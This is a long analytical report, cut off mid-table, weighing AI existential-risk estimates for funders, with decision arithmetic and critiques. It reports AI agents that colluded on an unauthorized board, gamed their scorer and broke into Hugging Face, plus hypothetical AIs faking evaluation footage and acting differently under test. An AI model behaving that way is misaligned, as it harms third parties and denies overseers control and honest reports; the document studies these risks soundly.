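Raising Ord's 50 percent chance of human-level AI to the panel's 80 percent gives a total of 16 percent, although the panel used a different definition and a slightly shorter period. News of faster progress can't raise the total much further, because even if human-level AI were certain, the total would be 20 percent, double Ord's answer. Ord also puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if human-level AI is built. That estimate is a judgement that could still fall to 1 percent or rise to 50, and no benchmark measures this chance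 directly. Most of the dispute about Ord's total is about whether that estimate is reasonable.

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the estimate into six steps, from the feasibility of advanced AI before 2070 to a permanent loss of human power. He multiplied his probabilities for the steps (65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent) and got about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to above 10 percent.

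But multiplying a long chain of probabilities introduces its own bias. Ten steps at 80 percent each give only 11 percent, so a sceptic can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. Silver's arithmetic was correct, but a candidate who clears three hurdles has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his chances at the others should go up. A forecaster should estimate each probability as if all the earlier steps had already happened. Yudkowsky calls the failure to do this the multiple-stage fallacy.

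Leaving out steps causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance to human-level AI and a 50 percent chance that it then seeks power against its makers' wishes, and announces a p(doom) of 40 percent. Doom also requires that the AI succeed and that its success be permanent. If those have chances of 25 and 50 percent, p(doom) falls to 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 5 percent. Marcus is objecting to a missing step of this kind when he complains that nobody explains how a hostile machine would reach every last human.

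An estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe will be too low if it leaves out some of the ways one could happen. If rogue AI has a 5 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, an AI-assisted dictatorship 3 percent and an engineered plague 2 percent, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98), or 9.7 percent.

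*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, has an ending in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. In Pinker's summary, the AI first waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. Each added detail makes that exact story less likely, but the story can still show that a route to catastrophe exists. A funder should ask how likely it is that any such route works.

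Pinker's older objection, in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), is that doomers keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Koçak and colleagues did find that pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47, but that difference is much too small to settle the dispute. The objection depends on how doubtful the premises are, and Pinker thinks the premise about intelligence is the most doubtful.

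### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, had been criticizing doomers on social media when Alexander challenged him to a public debate on 20 September 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander then answered Pinker's arguments in writing.

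Pinker's first argument is that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull people, clever people, and finally an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it depends on knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. If he is right, Ord's calculation depends on a phrase, "more intelligent than humanity", that may not describe anything that could exist.

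Alexander replies that he needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects the process that produced the improvement to continue, and he sees no reason for it to stop just short of human ability. He also defends the idea of general intelligence. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI systems, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. He grants that today's AIs are uneven, but argues that a system that keeps improving should eventually beat people even at its weakest subjects. He compares Pinker's argument to a joke paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

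Aaronson also criticizes Pinker's record. In 2022 the two argued about whether larger language models would overcome GPT-3's failures. Aaronson recalls in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-4 could reliably add one trophy to two, which GPT-3 could not, and OpenAI has since announced that an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his letter.

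Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep getting more capable. But a catastrophe also requires that capability bring power, and there is less evidence for that. Benchmarks mostly contain problems with quick, clear answers. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) points out that AI has advanced fastest where feedback is quick and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and that curing cancer or running a society is different. Its main example is the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos accounted for about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. The columnist Hanania similarly defends the idea that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in *pinker on alignment and intelligence*.

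These are good reasons to expect a slower and more visible catastrophe, but they don't rule one out. In *AI 2027*, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories while people still trust it, before it attacks anyone.

Pinker also argues that doomers confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They answer that a machine could seek power without enjoying it, because power would help it achieve its other goals. Pinker takes some AI dangers seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained agents, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Alexander also wants better safety research, along with an international agreement to slow down. They disagree less about what to do than their estimates of "preposterous" and 20 percent suggest.

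### Whether people could stop it on the way

Someone who accepts that a dangerous superintelligence is possible may still think that people would have many chances to prevent the worst. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. In their reconstruction, a threatening superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, including the decision to build it, its control over the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and people's chance to shut it down. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well.

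Pinker gave the shortest version in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, writing of an all-powerful doomsday computer, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Richards and colleagues add that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and switch the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mostly from misuse.

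Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could stop a superintelligence once it exists. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and science. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and copy itself to other places before anyone tried to shut it down. They think people have a better chance of stopping before they build it, but they would have to recognize the danger in time and then cooperate. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, developers understand little of how their models work, and no leading company joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

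This reply is strong against Schmidt's off switch but weaker against the argument as a whole, because it assumes a machine that already has every ability it needs. A system that was brilliant at programming but mediocre at deception might fail at an early checkpoint, and people would learn from the attempt. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), by the economist Daron Acemoglu, takes a similar view of the agents that recently hacked outside systems. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. His conclusion depends heavily on that condition, which the companies didn't meet in those cases.

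The point about cooperation also needs updating, because the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. That makes the checkpoint more plausible than it was, but calling for a slowdown is much easier than giving up a lead, and nobody has shown that the checkpoint works.

A funder can quantify the disagreement. If each of five checkpoints has an independent 50 percent chance of failing, all five fail with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one cause, such as a machine that deceives everyone, defeats all five together. The chance of total failure becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.03, or about 22 percent. Work on detecting deception could reduce that figure much more than adding a sixth checkpoint of the same kind, which would barely change it.

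### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, a physicist can calculate from a tested theory, and a forecaster with neither can only offer a personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published estimates as feelings presented as numbers.

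A good forecasting record doesn't make the estimates reliable either, because small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 37 percent if each event's true probability was 1 percent, and 99 percent if it was 0.01 percent. The record can't distinguish between these two estimates, even though they differ by a factor of 100, which could be enough to determine a budget.

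*red teaming existential risk from ai* adds that forecasts lose accuracy so quickly that those looking more than about ten years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that the base rate of human extinction is zero. The base-rate argument is weaker, as the post partly concedes. Humanity's survival so far is evidence about long-standing risks such as volcanoes and asteroids, but people have never shared the planet with machines more capable than themselves.

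Defenders of p(doom) reply that a funding decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a funder values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion and declines to spend $20 million on a programme that it believes would cut the risk by a hundredth. The programme breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000, because 0.00002 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $20 million. By declining, the funder acts as if the probability were lower than that.

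The reply works only for a funder that accepts those other figures and decides by expected value. A funder that refuses may instead doubt that the programme would work, or distrust expected value when probabilities are this uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political objection that the reply doesn't address. They think that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is a poor reason. This objection is much stronger against a ban on AI research than against a research grant, which restricts nobody. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

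### Using a range

That advice is compatible with using numbers, provided the funder uses several. Suppose it has $10 million and two candidates. A fraud programme would save $50 million. A safety programme would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by one part in 10,000, so that a 10 percent risk would become 9.999 percent. Keeping $100 trillion as a placeholder for the loss, the expected gain from the safety programme depends on whom the funder believes:

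| Source of the estimate | Probability | Expected gain from the safety programme |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $38 million |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | $300 million |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | $500 million |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | $1 billion |

The estimates cover slightly different outcomes and dates, but the safety programme is the better choice under both Ord's estimate and the median researcher's, so the funder doesn't have to decide which is right. The two programmes are equally good at a probability of 0.5 percent. The funder only has to judge whether the true figure is above or below that, which is much easier than choosing a specific p(doom).

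Averaging the estimates into one number would hide the disagreement between them, and the result would depend on the kind of average. The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 debate ended at 20 and 0.12 percent. Their ordinary average is about 10 percent, while their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is about 1.5 percent. A funder that thinks each group equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average in an expected-value calculation, though nearly all of that average comes from the worried group's estimate.

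The safety programme's effect is as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe. If the programme cuts the risk by one part in 100,000 instead, every gain in the table shrinks to a tenth and the break-even probability rises to 5 percent, which is the median researcher's estimate. A small trial of whether the programme works would then be more useful to the funder than another survey of p(doom).

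## Decide whether to work on problems not yet observed

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a funder cannot test a safety programme on one. Critics therefore complain that existential-risk researchers study theoretical problems. In their view, these researchers imagine how such a machine would misbehave and ask for money to prevent it, while people who work on fraud or biased hiring software start from victims they can count.

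### Ranking risks by evidence

El Louadi turned this complaint into a ranking in November 2025. His table divides AI risks into an observable level, which fills the first three rows below, and a speculative level:

| Risk | Evidence | Timing | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | Documented | Immediate | High |
| Amplified bias | Measured | Immediate | Medium |
| Concentration of power | Quantified | Ongoing | Low |
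| Misaligned superintelligence | Hypothetical | 5 to 10 years or more | Near zero |
| Recursive self-improvement | Unobserved | Unknown | Currently intractable |

He argues that attention to the bottom two rows diverts money into rules that nobody can design until the machine exists, and that it lets the largest companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety.

His tractability ratings are less well supported than his ratings of the evidence, because he gives no measurements for them. He classes the alignment failures of present models as observable and highly tractable, since standard techniques have cut measured catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude. Work on a misaligned superintelligence might partly extend those techniques, which would make the problem at least somewhat tractable. He also wants governments to act on concentrated power despite rating its tractability low,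 so he doesn't treat a low rating as a reason to leave a problem alone.

El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. How much more depends on when the theory says that signs should appear. Suppose a funder starts with a 5 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. If a dangerous world had a 50 percent chance of showing clear signs by 2025, and a safe world had none, then seeing no signs lowers the estimate to:

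(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) = 2.6 percent.

If the dangerous world had only a 10 percent chance of showing signs by then, the estimate falls only slightly, to 4.5 percent. Good's 1965 argument was about a machine that already designs machines better than engineers do, so a lack of signs in the decades before such a machine exists is weak evidence against the danger. But anyone who gives this answer should tell the critics which signs to expect, and when.

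### Why machines with different goals might all seek power

The main theoretical claim in the field is instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would find the same things useful for reaching them. The argument from this idea to catastrophe has four steps:

1. An AI system has some final goal, such as curing a disease or making money.
2. Whatever the goal, the system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on and controls more resources.
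3. A capable system will recognize this and try to get those things.
4. It will want so much of them that, if it succeeds, people will permanently lose control of their future.

Two of the six steps in Carlsmith's estimate rely on this argument. The first is that safe systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy, and the second is that some misaligned systems would then seek power over people in high-impact ways. If the chance of such power-seeking is 6.5 percent instead of his 65 percent, his total falls to about 0.5 percent.

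In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this means AIs will seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. And just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world, an AI that seeks some power may not seek enough to disempower humanity.

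Doomers often answer that an AI's makers will fail to give it those restraining goals. One way to fail is to reward the wrong thing. In a simulation, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. An AI can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

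Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that a small misalignment, such as slightly overvaluing green tea, is far from a catastrophic one. He also points out that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

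That last piece of evidence is weak, because an AI may understand human values without acting on them. A model can describe the right action in a conversation and still take a different one when a reward depends on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward.

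### A theorem about staying switched on

In 2021 Alex Turner and several colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They described the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and defined an agent's power in a state *s* as how well it could expect to do from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for the present state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

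Suppose switching off leads to one permanent state, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent's power is 0.5 when it is off and 0.9 when it is on, because the best of nine random draws averages 0.9. Shutdown is the best of the ten states for only one goal in ten. The theorems extend this to any case where one choice offers all the options of another and more. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

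Thorstad makes three objections. The first is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which is very different from taking over the world. An agent that wants to save whales, for example, also does better if it stays on.

He then replaces the single "off" state in the example with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to enter the network, which would give engineers an easy fix. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that entering the network amounts to being shut down, then counting states does little to predict what agents will do.

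His last and most important objection is that nobody picks an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random. How dangerous people and machines are depends on how they acquire their values. Someone who helps an old woman across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make that person more dangerous.

Readers of a 2021 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a similar argument about bridges. One pointed out that most physically possible bridges would fall down immediately, but real bridges rarely do because engineers don't choose designs at random. Another replied that nobody can yet sketch an AI equivalent of a bridge that stands up. Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on how good AI training is, which the theorems cannot establish.

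### What is left of the argument

The best replies to Thorstad don't rely on the claim that almost every goal leads to conquest. Rendall and colleagues, who were not answering him directly, argue that an AI could destroy humanity as a by-product of using resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric plant. In this scenario the AI need not be hostile, but it must still seek resources on an enormous scale and care too little about people to stop.

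Their argument from competition is stronger. States and companies will want AI systems that serve their own interests, and those that don't put power first may lose influence to rivals that do. Power-seeking could then spread even if most possible AIs would never seek power, because competitors would keep choosing the ones that did. How far it spreads depends on how fierce the competition becomes and whether governments restrain it.

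Thorstad shows that the leading arguments do not establish that a wide range of AIs would seek catastrophic power, though he doesn't show that the claim is false. A funder should therefore lower its estimate for this step if it had relied on the theorems, and should look more closely at how actual systems behave when power would help them. Thorstad concludes that the answer depends on assumptions about how a system works and learns, which is a good reason to fund tests of those assumptions.

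### Designing for the worst case

Some researchers assume the worst even when they think it unlikely. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several reasons for doing this, which he thinks people often confuse.

One reason to work on problems not yet observed is that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. If ten clever people check its plans, it will look for the plan whose danger they miss, so blocking most of its options achieves little. Slashdot's *Inside The Twisted Mind of Bruce Schneier* summarizes a 2008 essay in which Schneier, a security expert, says people in his profession always look for ways someone could beat a system. Yudkowsky has long urged alignment researchers to adopt this "security mindset".

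The reasoning changes when there is no adversary. Shlegeris admits he had confused a misaligned AI, which might try to defeat its makers, with the training process that produces it, which isn't trying to defeat anyone. If half of the models that training might produce are safe, the makers have a 50 percent chance of getting a safe one. They learn little from knowing that dangerous models are possible until they know how common those models are.

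A further reason comes from cryptography. The inventors of modern encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this was usually false, but encryption that withstands constant eavesdropping also works when nobody is listening, so its users don't have to guess whether anyone is. A commenter on Shlegeris's post adds that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than a realistic one.

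Some failures also can't be corrected afterward. A bank can repair its payment system after a theft, but Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. If they are right, researchers can't wait for the decisive failure and then learn from it. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, researchers can learn from smaller failures first, and the case for starting from theory is weaker.

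Shlegeris's remaining argument is that work does the most good when doom and success are about equally likely. He supposes that humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as alignment research progresses. On that assumption, a little extra progress lowers the chance of doom, *p*, in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and 0.0099 when *p* is 1 or 99 percent, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at 50 percent. Someone who thinks doom unlikely should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than expected, while someone who thinks it nearly certain should prepare for a better one.

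But the funder also has to consider how likely each world is. Suppose there is a 98 percent chance that we live in an easy world, where the chance of doom is 1 percent, and a 2 percent chance that we live in a hard one, where it is 50 percent. Work aimed at the easy world scores 0.98 × 0.0099 = 0.0097, and work aimed at the hard world scores 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. The easy world is the better target in this example, even though doom is less likely there.

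### Christiano's method

Christiano's post *My research methodology* (2021) describes an example of worst-case research. He wants a training method that never produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He proposes a method and tries to tell a plausible story in which it fails. If he can, he changes the method or starts again.

Christiano's first example is an AI that predicts what cameras will show if it carries out a plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans that should look good to them. In his failure story, the AI finds a plan to gain influence in ways people can't see and use that influence to fake the camera footage. The raters see a wonderful future that never happens. The story is consistent with everything Christiano knows about the world, and that is enough for him to look for a better method, even though he doesn't claim to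 know when an AI would do this or to be certain that it would.

He can reject an idea this way much faster than with an experiment, and the work doesn't depend on guessing what future AI will look like. He also checks the stories themselves. One required a computer to simulate the physical world in full detail, including itself, which is impossible, so he rejected that version and kept a more modest one.

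Christiano guessed that he had a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. He also saw roughly a 50 percent chance that theory would produce no big insight and only experiments would matter, so he wanted both kinds of work to proceed at once. Funders should also support both. Searching for such a method is a reasonable gamble for part of a research budget, but "plausible" is vague, and a researcher with enough imagination could reject every proposal.

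### Schneier's objection

Schneier has also criticized worst-case thinking. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), which is about terrorism and security rather than AI, he complained that people imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain, ignoring both its probability and the cost of preventing it. Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) gives the example of Dick Cheney, who reportedly said as US vice president that the government must respond to a 1 percent chance of Pakistani scientists helping Al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

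Suppose a $20 million programme would prevent a $500 million loss that has a 1 percent chance of happening. The expected saving is $5 million, so the programme isn't worth its cost. An official who treats the loss as certain would expect to save $500 million and mistakenly approve the programme.

Schneier also objects that worst-case thinking can support opposite policies. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run out of electricity. In the AI debate, many people cite the danger of a misaligned superintelligence as a reason to slow down. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the same danger as a reason for the United States to race ahead, so that its lead would give it time to make its systems safe. We can't tell which policy would make a scenario less likely just from how frightening the scenario is.

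The objection is strong against officials who treat a possibility as a certainty, but weaker against worst-case research. A cryptographer who assumes a spy on every line isn't estimating how many spies there are. Shlegeris credits his colleague Mary Phuong with distinguishing between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on cases where they do. Choosing to work on those cases doesn't require a high probability of disaster.

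Planning for the worst case does need a limit on cost. One reader of Schneier's essay observed that designing every building in the United States to withstand the worst imaginable earthquake would make construction unaffordable in most of the country. Christiano tries to set such a limit by accepting only training techniques that remain competitive. Companies might adopt a safe technique that costs 1 percent more than an unsafe one, but they would probably refuse one that costs a hundred times as much.

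Theoretical work can also keep a risk high on the list of priorities because nobody understands the risk well. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has noticed that the existential-risk community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. People may give a vague danger a 10 percent chance when they first hear of it and never learn enough to change their minds. If further research could settle the question, they should expect a 90 percent chance that the danger would turn out not to be real. This uncertainty is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify treating the 10 percent estimate as a finding.

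### The July 2026 break-in

El Louadi's paper lists misaligned superintelligence as "none observed". That is still literally true, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at the company.

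About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF). The agents were trying to beat the program that scored their test. Within four hours they found a way of cheating that worked throughout the test, then they worked together for days to make the scorer accept it, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation. Citing OpenAI's 37-page report, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI didn't know at the time that the agents were attacking another company.

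Several theoretical predictions came true. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued that future systems trained like the best models of the time could learn to deceive people for a higher reward. One of Christiano's 2021 stories involved an agent that corrupts the benchmarks its makers use to judge its work. In July the agents pursued a score instead of the purpose behind it. To help with this, they obtained access and cooperation that nobody had given them. They harmed Hugging Face as a by-product, much as one would expect from Rendall and colleagues' argument.

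The incident also weakens Thorstad's reassurance that models grasp what people mean. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and declined to take part, according to an extract from the investigation posted on LessWrong. Hundreds of others went ahead, whatever they understood about it.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a "major warning shot" and fears it may be the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The attack is strong evidence that today's AI companies can lose control of their agents for days.

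The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do. The published findings don't show them seeking lasting power over people. People eventually found out and contained them, which a superintelligence might have prevented.

The funder can put rough numbers on this. Suppose it again starts at 5 percent, and thinks an incident like July's had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. The new estimate is:

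(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 8.7 percent.

That is a large change in the estimate, but catastrophe remains unlikely. The estimate should change less for someone who thinks clumsy, reckless testing would have produced such an incident almost as often in a safe world.

The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI limited the investigators to the events of 7 to 13 July and redacted parts of their report, though the investigators say the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One reader on LessWrong wanted the kind of access that crash investigators get. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and check how often similar incidents occurred in training. The cause matters to a funder because OpenAI may be able to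 fix the problem easily if one unusual training task taught the agents to cheat. The problem will be much harder to remove if ordinary training for high scores produces the same behaviour across many models.

### A test for theoretical problems

Before paying for work on a problem that nobody has observed, a funder should ask what early sign the theory predicts, by when, and what result would lower the problem's priority. Without those answers, people can fit the theory to any result. For example, they could treat an AI's bad behaviour as evidence of danger and its good behaviour as possible deception. An AI could in fact behave well to hide its intentions, but if good behaviour can never count as evidence against the theory, bad behaviour can't be strong evidence for it.

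A funder might write down conditions like these in October 2026:

| Theoretical problem | Early sign | Deadline | Result that would lower its priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents seek more power than their tasks need | Agents with many unrelated tasks gather extra access or resist shutdown, and do so more often as models improve | End of 2027 | The rate falls as models improve, in ordinary use as well as in tests |
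| Models behave well only when they suspect a test | Models break more rules when investigators disguise the test | End of 2027 | Several new models behave the same way in both conditions |
| AI speeds up its own development without limit | Each round of AI-designed improvements is larger and faster than the last | End of 2028 | The gains shrink from round to round, even with more computing power |

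The funder should also decide in advance how much testing is enough. If investigators watch 3,000 independent runs and no agent seeks extra power, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But a company running a million agents could still see hundreds of incidents at a rate just below that. Rendall and colleagues also note that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so finding no incidents in obvious tests isn't enough to lower the problem's priority.

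A theoretical problem can be worth testing for even when it isn't yet worth a full programme. Suppose a $10 million programme would bring $30 million of benefit if the problem is real and nothing if it isn't, and the funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it's real. Funding the programme now has an expected value of 0.20 × $30 million − $10 million, a loss of $4 million. If a $1 million experiment could first show whether the problem is real, the funder would spend the $10 million only if it was. The expected value would then be 0.20 × ($30 million − $10 million) − $1 million, a gain of $3 million.

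Real experiments will be less decisive, and waiting for one is risky if the main work takes years. Some theories also predict no sign before the catastrophe. The funder can then judge only the argument, and should first pay people to challenge its weakest premise.

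## Value the catastrophe by the lives of people now alive

The examples so far used a placeholder value of $100 trillion for an existential catastrophe. A funder can replace that figure by counting the people now alive and valuing their deaths as governments do when they write rules for cars or air pollution. This avoids the question of whether future generations count. Two prominent calculations of this kind imply that the United States should spend far more than it does on preventing catastrophes.

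### What a $10 million life means

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend, across many people, to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate it from small risks, either by asking people what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year, often by 1 in 10,000, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, but this doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that sum.

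The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) rounds this to $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person (0.01 × $10 million), which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of that output.

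At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, 34 times the placeholder. With this figure, the fraud and safety programmes compared earlier are equally good when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.015 percent, down from 0.5 percent.

Jones supports the $100,000 figure by pointing to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount.

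### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who has an income, *y*, for a period of about ten years. The person divides it between consumption, *c*, and mitigation, *x*, meaning money spent on making AI safer. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

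Here *u*(*c*) is the well-being, or utility, that the person gets from consuming *c*. *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β, a number slightly below 1, discounts it because it comes later. The sum does not include the utility of people who are not yet born.

The person should keep moving money into mitigation until the last dollar does equal good in either use:

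*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(*x*) is how much one more dollar of mitigation lowers the risk, and multiplying by β*V* gives the value of that reduction. If *s* is the share of income spent on mitigation, so that *s* = *x*/*y*, the equation becomes

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

- η is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent.
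- δ is the risk of extinction at that level of spending.
- *v* is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, or β*V* / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) in the earlier symbols. Average consumption was $56,000 in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it.

Jones takes 0.01 as a low value for η and 1 percent as a reasonable risk:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

When *s* is this small, *s* / (1 − *s*) is almost the same as *s*, so the answer is about 1.8 percent of GDP. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal". By March he had softened that to "could be optimal".

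The caution is justified because he calls his figure for η plausible but cites no measurement of it. A fixed η also makes the first dollars look extremely effective. Going from $1 to $2 would cut the risk by the same proportion as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, because both double spending. Under the formula, some spending is therefore worthwhile however small the risk is.

In his full model, the first dollars have a limited effect. He assumes that half of a 1 percent risk can never be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. After spending *k* years' worth of GDP, the risk that remains is

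0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ᵏ.

One year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

### What the model recommends

Jones then solves for the best level of spending and varies his assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
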